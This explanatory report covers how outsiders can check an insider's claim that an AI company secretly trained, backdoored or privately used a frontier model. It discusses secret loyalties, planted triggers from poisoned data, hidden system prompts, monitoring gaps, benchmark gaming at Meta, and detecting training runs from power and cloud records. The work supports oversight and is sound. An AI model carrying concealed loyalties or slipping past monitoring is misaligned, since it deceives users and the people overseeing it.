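# Verifying an Insider's Allegation of Frontier AI Misuse Without Access to the Model

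## What might an insider allege, and what traces would the misconduct leave?

Verifying an insider's allegation of frontier AI misuse means finding out, without running or inspecting the model, whether an AI company's leaders have secretly trained, altered or used one of its models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The handful of companies that build these models keep them on computers they control. The public can exchange text with released models but cannot inspect their internals, and cannot reach unreleased ones at all. An official, director or reporter who hears an employee's allegation therefore cannot examine the model and has to look for corroboration, meaning evidence that does not come from the employee. Where to look depends on what the employee says happened.

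### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to text. A company produces the weights in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust them repeatedly until the model's output is close to what the company wants. Fine-tuning is a shorter, cheaper training run that changes an existing model's behaviour. Staff assemble examples of the behaviour they want, and the run adjusts the weights so that the model behaves more like the examples. Companies routinely fine-tune models to be polite, code better or refuse to help with weapons, and they could use the same procedure to make a model favour a person.

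A programmer can find the bad line in ordinary software, but a model picks up its behaviour from patterns in data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that tampered training examples leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system. Tampering can also take very little data. The paper cites an experiment by researchers at the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion weights. So even an investigator with a full copy of the weights would find no written instruction in them to "favour the chief executive". If that instruction exists anywhere, it is in the training data or in a message from whoever ordered the training run.

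A company can also steer a model without changing its weights, by putting instructions in the system prompt, the text that the operator places before the user's message. Users usually can't see this text, but it is in plain language, so anyone who obtains it can read it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, observes that an employee free to set the system prompt could tell the model to always act in that employee's interest. It gives a mild real example from Grok 3, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whose system prompt at one point included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

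Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, with or without a public release, has become very large. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a later Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), collected what the companies had disclosed. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday by November. People read almost none of this activity. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. A few improper conversations would be surrounded by a great deal of ordinary traffic.

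### Three allegations

An insider may allege a secret training run, in which leaders made or changed a model without telling people who were entitled to know, such as the board or the company's safety staff. The company could then hold capabilities that nobody outside has prepared for. Stix and colleagues argue that outsiders would have little warning of advances that come from better software rather than more hardware, because there would be no new data centre or large chip order to notice.

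An insider might also allege that a model already in public use carries hidden instructions, either in its system prompt or in its weights. A secret loyalty is a concealed tendency, instilled by training, to advance the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* sorts these loyalties by how often they affect the model's behavior and how much the model decides for itself. They range from a model that takes one fixed action when it sees a password to one that looks for opportunities in every conversation and chooses whatever would help its principal most.

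Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives the fullest account of why a secretly loyal AI system would matter. They compare such a system to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else, and they think the person it secretly serves is most likely to be an executive at a leading AI company. They warn that a chief executive could have the company's internal models made loyal, that those models could pass the loyalty on to the successors they help build, and that later generations could eventually run inside a government or an army.

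In April 2025 the same report judged that inserting a loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work by people who might talk. That judgment is less reassuring now. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used about 60,000 synthetic conversations to train small open models to be loyal to one politician. They had no colleagues to deceive, so their experiment shows something about the labour involved but hardly anything about secrecy inside a company. The more important change is that AI now does more of the work. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite. People still supervise and approve its output, but each task that passes from an engineer to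 an agent removes a possible witness.

The remaining allegation is private use, in which a few people keep a powerful internal model for their own purposes. Forethought calls this exclusive access and is most concerned about models that surpass top human experts in areas such as cyber offence, weapons development and political strategy. It expects companies to restrict such models for good safety reasons. But the restrictions may not bind the chief executive, who could demand unmonitored access by arguing that it saves time or reduces legal liability, and employees would find it hard to refuse. Stix and colleagues also describe access narrowing from the whole company to selected teams and then to a few leaders, whose use gets little or no meaningful oversight.

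Each of these allegations can be true without the others. A loyalty in the weights requires a training run, but a hidden system prompt does not, and an executive can misuse a model that nobody has altered.

### What each would leave behind

Investigators can look for traces of deliberate tampering because someone has to carry it out. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an attacker must act on the company's training process from outside it, and so leaves traces in logs, data, the differences between successive versions of the weights, and the history of code changes. The argument applies better to a rogue engineer than to a chief executive, who may be able to have the logging switched off. But whoever receives that order will remember it and may have it in writing.

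| Allegation | Traces | Who holds them | Visible from outside | Innocent activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret training run | Chip reservations and job logs; power use; training data; saved copies of the weights; messages ordering the work | The company; its cloud or data-centre supplier, if it rents chips; the staff who ran the job | Little, unless the run is large enough to change power use or chip purchases | Exploratory models never meant for release; confidential work before a launch; safety research that makes misbehaving models on purpose |
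| Hidden instructions in the system prompt | The text itself; its edit history; approvals | The team that operates the chatbot | The chatbot's answers; sometimes the text, if the model repeats it | Undisclosed but ordinary instructions on tone, safety or format |
| Hidden instructions in the weights | Fine-tuning data; the run's logs; the weights before and after; internal test results | The company; whoever prepared the data | The chatbot's answers, if the loyalty shows in ordinary use | A bias or deference that the model picked up by accident |
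| Private use of an internal model | Account and permission records; usage logs, or a gap where logs should be; the computing load; the output | The company; the users; anyone who received the output | Almost nothing, except what the users do with the results | Leaders testing a model before release; custom set-ups that the monitoring misses |

The column on outside visibility is thin because internal use gives outsiders nothing to observe. When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it, and journalists and competitors watch it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds that internal deployment has no equivalent, and that information comes out only when the company chooses. Only the company has the facts that would settle an allegation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta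 Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies report some of them, including how an internal model relates to the public ones, what share of internal computing it uses, how many employees can use it and how senior they are, and whether the company logs their interactions. It also acknowledges that some of these answers would be useful to rivals, who could learn of a new training run long before the release. A company that has done nothing wrong may therefore still refuse to give them.

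Innocent explanations are common, and an investigator should expect to find them. For example, proof that a company has a powerful model the public has never seen is almost no evidence of wrongdoing. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2, which its staff use heavily, is one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

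Missing logs are more suspicious, but less so than they sound, because monitoring has gaps. In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, Steven Adler advised readers to assume that a company cannot see all the ways its staff use its models unless it says otherwise. Coverage has since improved but is still incomplete. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI puts the share of its internal coding-agent traffic that escapes monitoring at under 0.1%, mostly in custom or local set-ups. Published figures imply that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. At the same rate, as many as 50,000 to 100,000 of them would go unmonitored.

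Larger lapses happen too. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among the company's disclosures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a safeguard against biological weapons failed to run for eleven months on contractor traffic from some 50,000 people. At such a company, a missing log does not show whether an account went unlogged through conspiracy or oversight.

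Favouritism in a chatbot's answers is ambiguous in the same way. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. The LessWrong essay suggests that accidental loyalties, if they prove common, would make deliberate ones easier to pass off as accidents. It adds that an employee might claim to have built a separate model with a secret loyalty for research, and say that its transcripts must have leaked into the suspect model's training data. According to the essay, this story would probably not survive scrutiny. A real research project would presumably have left a proposal, a team and some results.

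### Who is asking

A regulator may be able to compel documents and testimony, but the law on purely internal models is unsettled. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers them. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. A specific allegation is one way to break the circle, because the regulator then knows what to ask for.

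A board can ask for company records without going to court, but the people who would fetch them report to the chief executive, who may be the accused.

A journalist cannot compel anyone to provide evidence, so they have to rely on the source, any documents the source has kept, other people willing to talk, and the public chatbot.

### An invented case

The following case is invented and describes no real company or person. Later sections return to it.

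An employee of a leading AI company says that the chief executive had the company's best model fine-tuned to favour him, using 2,000 chips for ten days. The employee also says that a few people now use that model through an unlogged account, and that a version of it runs in the company's public chatbot.

The story contains all three allegations, and its parts need different evidence. The training run is the most concrete part. Two thousand chips for ten days is 480,000 chip-hours, and if the job ran, those hours came from a pool of chips that somebody manages. But the company could admit to the run and call it routine fine-tuning. To show that the run was meant to favour the chief executive, an investigator would need the training data, the instructions to the staff, or a test of the resulting model.

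The unlogged account may exist and still be one of the ordinary gaps described above, so it matters who asked for it, who has used it and for what. Calling the chatbot "a version" of the private model could mean that it has the same weights, that it is a smaller model trained on the private model's output, or that it is the normal public model with a new system prompt. The chatbot claim is the only part of the story that an outsider can begin to test today without anyone's permission. If the chatbot doesn't have the alleged problem, the employee is wrong about the public release but could still be right about the private model.

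## How much weight does an insider's word carry on its own?

When the employee in the invented case first comes forward, an outsider has only that person's account. A reasonable starting point is how often workplace allegations turn out to be right. Good figures exist for allegations at ordinary employers, but not for allegations about secret training runs or hidden loyalties.

### How often workplace reports prove correct

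The largest collection of reports is in NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells software for whistleblowing hotlines. In the median organisation, investigators found 44% of the allegations they settled to be correct or partly correct. The rate was about 50% for reports with a name attached and about a third for anonymous ones.

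That gap could exist even if anonymous reporters lie no more often than named ones. Investigators can ask a named person follow-up questions, while in the median organisation only 31% of anonymous reporters ever return to the system to answer them. People may also be more willing to sign a report when they have proof. An employee who accuses the chief executive has an obvious reason to stay anonymous even if the accusation is true.

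The rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. NAVEX's 44% is a share of resolved cases only, since it leaves out those that closed for lack of information. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Oversight of the Public Interest Disclosures Act 2022 Annual Report 2024–25* gives official figures for New South Wales, Australia, where public agencies dealt with 1,829 voluntary disclosures in a year and found serious wrongdoing in 146 matters. That is about 8%, but it isn't a true success rate, because the 1,829 includes disclosures that never reached the end of an investigation. The standard was also stricter than NAVEX's, since a partly correct complaint about something minor would not count.

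Rates vary just as much by subject. In NAVEX's data, investigators confirmed 79% of insider-trading reports and 74% of those about data privacy or misuse of company assets, but only 32% of discrimination reports and 16% of retaliation reports. A plausible explanation is that trades, expense claims and file access leave records, whereas discrimination and retaliation depend on why somebody did something. In the invented allegation, the training run should have left records, but its alleged purpose is a matter of intent.

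The 44% can't be applied directly to a frontier AI company. Nearly half of the reports in the data concern workplace conduct, such as incivility, harassment and pay, and the industries that contribute most are retail and health care. A typical hotline report alleges something that happens in large companies all the time, whereas a model may never have been trained to be secretly loyal to a chief executive. The organisations also investigated themselves, which may work well enough when the complaint is about a warehouse manager, but when it is about the chief executive, the people who decide whether to confirm it work for the accused. Finally, NAVEX excludes the result "insufficient information", which is very likely when the investigator can't examine the model.

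Even among ordinary employers, the rate depends heavily on who is investigating. It ranges from 8% to 83%, excluding the top and bottom tenth of organisations.

### Judging the account itself

Since the averages help so little, the assessment depends mostly on the particular account. An interviewer can break the allegation into parts and ask how the employee knows each one. An engineer who reserved the 2,000 chips knows that the job ran, but may have heard about its purpose from a colleague and may never have seen the unlogged account. If the interviewer asks only whether the allegation is true, the engineer will give a confident yes that doesn't separate firsthand knowledge from hearsay.

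Research on internal reporting gives some reason not to discount the second-hand parts of an insider's allegation, as most people would. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019) describes a study by the professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch of more than 2 million reports to over 1,000 listed US companies between 2004 and 2017. Managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. According to an abstract of Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025), which covers research on reports from the same years, they were nearly twice as likely to do so.

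Stubben and Welch explain this mainly by who chooses to report. People file petty complaints about things done to themselves, but rarely bother to report something trivial that happened to someone else. Those with direct knowledge of serious misconduct may also keep quiet because they took part in it. That could easily happen in the invented case, where the staff who prepared the training data would be reporting something they had helped to do.

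Another explanation is that managers suspect self-interest in people who report their own troubles. *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) suggests this from experiments on why managers favour second-hand reports. If so, the substantiation rate partly measures what managers are inclined to believe. These findings do not show that hearsay is a better guide to a single event, and Stubben and Welch themselves presume that first-hand information is more accurate in that case. An investigator should treat a second-hand claim as a lead and find the person who saw the event.

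Details deserve more attention than tone or confidence. Some can be checked, such as a date, the name of the computing cluster, the title of the job, or the person who approved it. An honest witness loses nothing by giving these, but someone inventing a story risks exposure with each one. Other details, such as the code name of an unreleased model or the layout of an internal tool, show only that the source has been inside the company. They help rule out an impostor, but a real employee can still be mistaken or dishonest. A detail also loses its value once it becomes public, so an interviewer should record what the source said and when. The interviewer should also avoid supplying facts that the source could repeat later.

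It is easy to give an insider's motive too much weight. A dismissed engineer, or one who has joined a competitor, has a reason to exaggerate. But people who discover misconduct often end up in a dispute with their employer because of it, so truthful sources often have grievances too. An employee who gives up a job and valuable shares to speak is less likely to be doing it on a whim, but may still have misread what they saw.

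Consistency needs similar care. Honest people misremember the order of meetings, and an account repeated in identical words may be rehearsed. A change in the central claim after new facts become public is more worrying. For example, suppose the employee first said that the public chatbot ran the altered model, then said that only the private one ever had, after outside tests found nothing. The later version would deserve less weight than if the employee had given it first.

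Documents can settle many of these doubts if they are real. Anyone can fake a screenshot of a chat in a few minutes, and a language model can write a plausible month of surrounding messages. An investigator should therefore ask for the original file rather than a printout or a picture. Many companies' mail servers add a cryptographic signature to each outgoing email, and an investigator with the complete message can often use it to check that the signed text hasn't changed since it was sent. Internal chat exports usually have no equivalent, so the best check is to compare them with a copy kept by another participant. An honest source may also pass on a document that somebody else forged.

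A genuine document can mislead as well. A plan to "train a model that favours the CEO" could describe a safety experiment, and a message that sounds like an order could be a joke between colleagues.

### Putting numbers on it

A likelihood ratio combines these judgments. It measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the allegation is true than if it is false. Suppose an employee would come forward with an account this detailed in 20% of cases where the allegation was true and 5% of cases where it was false. The ratio is then 20 divided by 5, or 4. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of whether the allegation is true.

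The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

**odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio**

Suppose that before the employee spoke, an investigator put the probability that the allegation was true at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Testimony with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. The allegation is now about three times as probable as before, but still more likely false than true. Whether 31% is enough to act on depends on the consequences of acting, including the harm if a believable story turns out to be false.

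If the investigator then obtains two independent documents, each with a ratio of 5, the odds become 4 × 5 × 5 to 9, or 100 to 9, a probability of about 92%. If both documents came from the same source and should count only once, the odds are 20 to 9, or about 69%. The table repeats the calculation for a more sceptical investigator and a less sceptical one.

| Probability before the testimony | After testimony (ratio 4) | Plus two independent documents (ratio 5 each) | Plus two documents that count once |
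|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% | 92% | 69% |
| 30% | 63% | 98% | 90% |

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often employees of AI companies make false allegations of this sort, and two careful people could easily disagree about a ratio by a factor of two or three. The arithmetic is still useful because it makes them state where they disagree. The same two independent documents would bring an investigator who starts at 1% to even odds and one who starts at 30% to near certainty.

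A substantiation rate such as 44% describes allegations that somebody has already made, so using it as the starting probability and then raising it because an insider came forward counts the testimony twice. Someone who starts from such a rate should adjust only for whatever makes this report better or worse than the average one, such as whether the reporter gave a name. NAVEX's named reports have odds of substantiation of about 1 to 1 and its anonymous ones about 1 to 2, so a name is associated with roughly double the odds. That is a modest difference, and some of it surely reflects the kinds of complaint that people are willing to sign.

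Each ratio also applies to a particular claim. If both documents in the example are chip reservations, the 92% is the probability that the run happened. The reservations barely change the probability of a secret loyalty, because routine fine-tuning would leave the same records.

### When two sources are really one

The gap between 92% and 69% comes entirely from whether the two documents are independent, which is easy to misjudge. The correct ratio for the second document is the one that takes the first as given. Suppose both are screenshots from the employee's phone. An employee who forged the first could easily have forged the second, so the second is nearly as probable if the allegation is false as if it is true, and its ratio is close to 1. If the documents are only partly dependent, the ratio falls between 1 and the value it would have if they were independent. A ratio of 2, for example,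 gives odds of 40 to 9, or about 82%.

The same reasoning applies to the employee's testimony and the employee's own documents. A saved message does a lot to rule out poor memory, since the employee can't have misremembered a date printed on it, but much less to rule out a deliberate lie, because an employee who made up the story could have made up the message too.

Counting witnesses can mislead in the same way. Five employees who all heard about the training run from one engineer count as one source. So do three newspapers quoting the same unnamed person, although readers may take them for three. A second source adds most when it reached the facts independently, such as a data-centre supplier's invoice alongside a message kept by someone who has never spoken to the employee. It is worth asking each new witness, before telling them anything, how they learned what they know and whom they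 have discussed it with.

### The Llama 4 allegation

A claim about Meta's Llama 4 models shows how these judgments work in practice. Meta released two of the models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Soon afterwards, an anonymous poster on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum in North America, claimed to have worked on them.

According to the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the writer said that the internal model remained well behind the best open models despite repeated training, and that company leaders then "suggested mixing various benchmark test sets into the post-training process" so that the results would look acceptable. A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing models, and post-training is the later stage of training, which includes fine-tuning. A model trained this way would see the test questions before being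 tested on them. The writer claimed to have resigned over this, and to have "also heard" that Meta's vice-president of AI had resigned for the same reason.

Nobody outside Meta had much reason to give the post great weight. The writer's identity was unproven, and VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* reports that readers doubted the post was authentic. Much of what made it plausible was already public. Users were complaining about Llama 4's performance, and the post mentioned their complaints. A news outlet had recently reported that Meta delayed the launch because the model fell short of internal expectations, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). An outsider could have built a convincing story from those facts. Only Meta could check the new details, such as a deadline at the end of April and the writer's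 resignation.

VentureBeat's reporting cast doubt on the hearsay about the vice-president. Readers were most likely to connect the post with Joelle Pineau, a senior research executive who had announced her departure the week before. But VentureBeat noted that she worked in a separate research unit, had thanked her managers warmly and had promoted the Llama 4 release herself. The thanks prove little, since departing executives usually offer them, but she would be unlikely to promote a product she was resigning over.

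Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, replied that the claim that the company had trained on test sets was "simply not true". He blamed the uneven quality on how various services had set up the new models. A company would probably deny such a thing whether or not it had happened, so the denial has a likelihood ratio not far from 1. Its wording is more informative. In translation, the post says that leaders *suggested* using test sets and implies, without quite stating, that staff did so. Al-Dahle denied that the training happened but did not address whether anyone had proposed it, so both statements could be literally true.

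Meanwhile, people found a different problem in Meta's own documents. Maverick had taken second place on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. As The Verge reported, Meta acknowledged in its fine print that the version on the site was an experimental one "optimized for conversationality", which the public could not download. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that it was a chat-optimised variant and said the company experimented with all kinds of variants. This did not explicitly break LMArena's rules, but the site said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons for people to inspect.

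More evidence came from outside the company later that month. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed records of LMArena comparisons and identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested there before the Llama 4 release. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will get an inflated result through luck alone, even if it never trains on a test question. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the site, as the paper discloses. The count did not rely on the anonymous post, so it is independent evidence of selective testing, but it is not evidence of what the post alleged.

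A much better-known insider, Meta's departing chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* adds that, by his account, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun spoke under his own name, and his claim fitted facts that were already public. But he had said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. He was also leaving on poor terms to start a company built on a rival approach. His account deserves more weight than the forum post, but less than his job title suggests.

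In April 2026, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions, fine-tuned for particular tasks, to raise its benchmark scores. Kahn doesn't say who made the admission or when. Kahn's claim is broader than the spokesperson's April 2025 statement, which concerned a single version on a single site.

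Meta did present scores from a model that the public could not use, and a senior insider has said that the practice extended to several benchmarks. Neither LeCun's remarks nor the admission that Kahn describes includes training on test data, so they don't prove the anonymous post. They should raise its probability somewhat, because a team willing to mislead people about one score is more likely to have misled them about another. The increase is limited, since a team that could get good scores by submitting special versions had less need of the test questions. Llama 4's poor results in public use are also inconclusive. Maverick scored 16% on an independent coding test, which is roughly what one might see from a model trained to pass other tests, a faulty installation or a weak model. To confirm the post, someone would need the post-training data, or a message from the person who ordered the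 test questions to be added to it.

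## Can a secret training run be seen from outside the company?

The employee in the invented case says 2,000 chips ran for ten days. Chips need electricity, cooling and a building, and somebody has to pay for them, so the run might have left evidence outside the company. Outsiders can often find a large AI data centre and estimate how many chips it holds. They have far more trouble telling what the chips are doing, and a 2,000-chip job is too small to notice at a site with 200,000 chips.

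### How analysts estimate capacity

The most detailed public estimates come from the Frontier Data Centers Hub, a database run by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or social media, and then look for it in satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

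Cooling is the most useful of these because the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the site has to get rid of. The analysts identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure the fans. They then estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and apply a formula:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

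IT power is the electricity the computing equipment uses, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. The analysts multiply IT power by about 1.2 for a giant cloud company, or 1.4 for anyone else, to get the site's peak power. To get the number of chips, they divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including a share of the servers and networking. They often have to guess the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases.

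Air-quality permits provide a separate check. A US data centre normally needs one because diesel generators and gas turbines pollute the air, and the permit lists the number and size of its generators. However, these plans can change, and backup generators can cover far less than a site's full load, especially at the largest AI data centres. Substations and utility announcements help show how much power the grid can deliver. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six such sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts (MW), and Epoch AI settled on 147.

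Based on product specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity can be as much as double or half the model's figure. In practice the errors have been smaller, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. When the analysts mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

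### Where images have contradicted companies

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images of two sites with what companies had said or were permitted to do there. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel appears to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the data centre's opening date also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase.

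The other site is Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. According to a report from the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The report also estimates, from the size of a new substation, that it could supply about 150 MW, which matched the local utility's plans. The report's author had worked on Epoch's hub, so the two projects should not count as independent sources on Colossus.

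Satellite images can also reveal exaggerated capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling at xAI's next site, Colossus 2, despite claims of a gigawatt.

In all these cases, the evidence was outdoors. A satellite can photograph the foundations of a building that a company claims to have finished, but a company can secretly retrain a model in a finished building without changing anything outside. The Federation of American Scientists therefore considers satellite images better for following construction than for following what happens afterwards.

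### Two training runs in megawatts

A training run's power use can be roughly estimated from the number of chips. Epoch AI's page on the original Memphis site, *Colossus 1*, puts 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 139 MW of IT power, or 1.39 kilowatts (kW) per chip. In tests cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), an H100 server, which normally holds eight chips, peaked at 8.4 kW during training against a rating of 10.2 kW. That is 1.05 kW per chip at the measured peak and 1.28 kW at the rating, before adding equipment outside the server, so Epoch AI's figure is plausible.

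The table applies 1.39 kW to the invented run and to a large pretraining run, the long initial training that produces a new model. It assumes that pretraining takes 100 days, which *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes as typical. The last row compares both runs with a site in Nebraska, whose IT power Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates at 237 MW.

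| | Large pretraining run | Invented fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Length | 100 days | 10 days |
| Chip-hours | 240 million | 480,000 |
| IT power | 139 MW | 2.8 MW |
| Power including cooling and other overheads (× 1.4) | 195 MW | 3.9 MW |
| Energy used by the computers | 334 gigawatt-hours | 0.67 gigawatt-hours |
| Share of Google Omaha's IT power | 59% | 1.2% |

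The Omaha site uses Google's own chips rather than H100s, so the last row compares only scale. Newer chips would not change the comparison much. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites SpaceX's share-offering document, which gives 210 MW for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, or 1.9 kW each. Even at that rate, and with some allowance for networking, 2,000 chips would use less than 2% of the Omaha site's power.

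The hypothetical run would be too small to detect, given the error in the estimate. If the true figure for Omaha is within a factor of 1.4 of 237 MW, it could be anywhere from 169 to 332 MW, a range nearly 60 times as wide as the run's 2.8 MW. Even a perfect estimate would not reveal the run, because it would measure how much power the site can use, and the run needs no new equipment. If the 2,000 chips would otherwise have been doing other work, the electricity bill would hardly change either.

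The pretraining run would be easier to see from outside, at least if the company has to build a site for it. At 195 MW, it would use about as much electricity as 195,000 American homes, by the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that a gigawatt supplies around a million. But such runs are becoming easier to hide among other work. The leading data centres of mid-2024 had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of about 1.1 million, so a run that would have filled the largest site in mid-2024 would take up about 9% of Colossus 2.

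### Heat and electricity readings

Infrared cameras can show whether a building is giving off heat. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out when a data centre has started operating. The Federation of American Scientists points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can pick out details about 3.5 metres across, but leaves its use on data centres to future research. Heat is good evidence that chips are running but poor evidence of training, since chips also heat up when they run a model to answer users' questions.

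Electricity readings can reveal more. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a program that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. On simulated data, the program detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Because it responds to the rhythm, other machinery with a similar cycle could also set it off.

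The method needs a meter at the site that takes at least two readings a second. The simulated run accounted for 90% of the computing load. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated four fine-tuning jobs, each with 1.25% of the load, as part of the background that the detector should ignore. The invented run would take up about the same share of the load at Omaha as one of those jobs.

### Commercial traces

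A company that has to buy chips for a secret project leaves records with other companies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments could look for unexplained imports of AI chips in customs data and ask banks to report unusual purchases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds suppliers of a data centre's other specialised parts as another source of records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers have already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. These methods work best against someone who is not supposed to have the chips. A leading AI company already has plenty and would not need to buy more for the invented run.

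Financing documents are unusually informative because a company that sells shares to the public must describe its business. SpaceX's filing gave the number of processors and the amount of power for successive stages of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI matched these figures to what it saw in the images. But such documents describe whole sites and would not mention an individual training run.

Cloud records are more direct evidence of a training run. Seferis and Fist explain that customers have to tell a cloud provider how many machines they want, what kind, and for how long. Providers also track energy use and network traffic to keep the equipment working, but they don't collect the customer's code or data. If the company rented 2,000 chips for this job, the provider should have a record of the number and the dates. If it rents an entire site under a long contract, the invoice may be the same whether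 or not the run took place.

An order to a data supplier could be evidence of a training run's purpose, unlike the other records. AI companies pay outside firms for example conversations and for ratings of a model's answers, and a request for conversations that favour the chief executive would be hard to explain innocently. But the company may never have placed an order, because it could use synthetic conversations instead, as Lamerton and Roger did to make their politician-favouring models.

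| Trace | What is usually public | Who else could be asked | What it could show about the invented run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Some totals; estimates by researchers | Chip makers, distributors, customs agencies | Little, if the company already had the chips |
| Cloud contracts | The largest deals, when the parties announce them | Cloud providers, data-centre owners | That the company had enough capacity |
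| Invoices and reservations | Nothing | Cloud providers | The number of chips and the dates, if the company rented them for this job |
| Data orders | Very little | Data suppliers and the people who wrote the examples | What the company wanted the model to learn |
| Financing documents | Share-offering documents and other required filings | Lenders, investors | The size of a site |

A journalist can approach any of these firms, but most will have promised their customers confidentiality and will probably refuse to help. An agency that can compel the firms to produce invoices is more likely to succeed.

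### One run across several accounts

A customer might try to hide a large training run from cloud providers by splitting it among several accounts, much as people split a large payment to stay under a bank's reporting limit. Seferis and Fist argue that providers could detect this using records they mostly already have.

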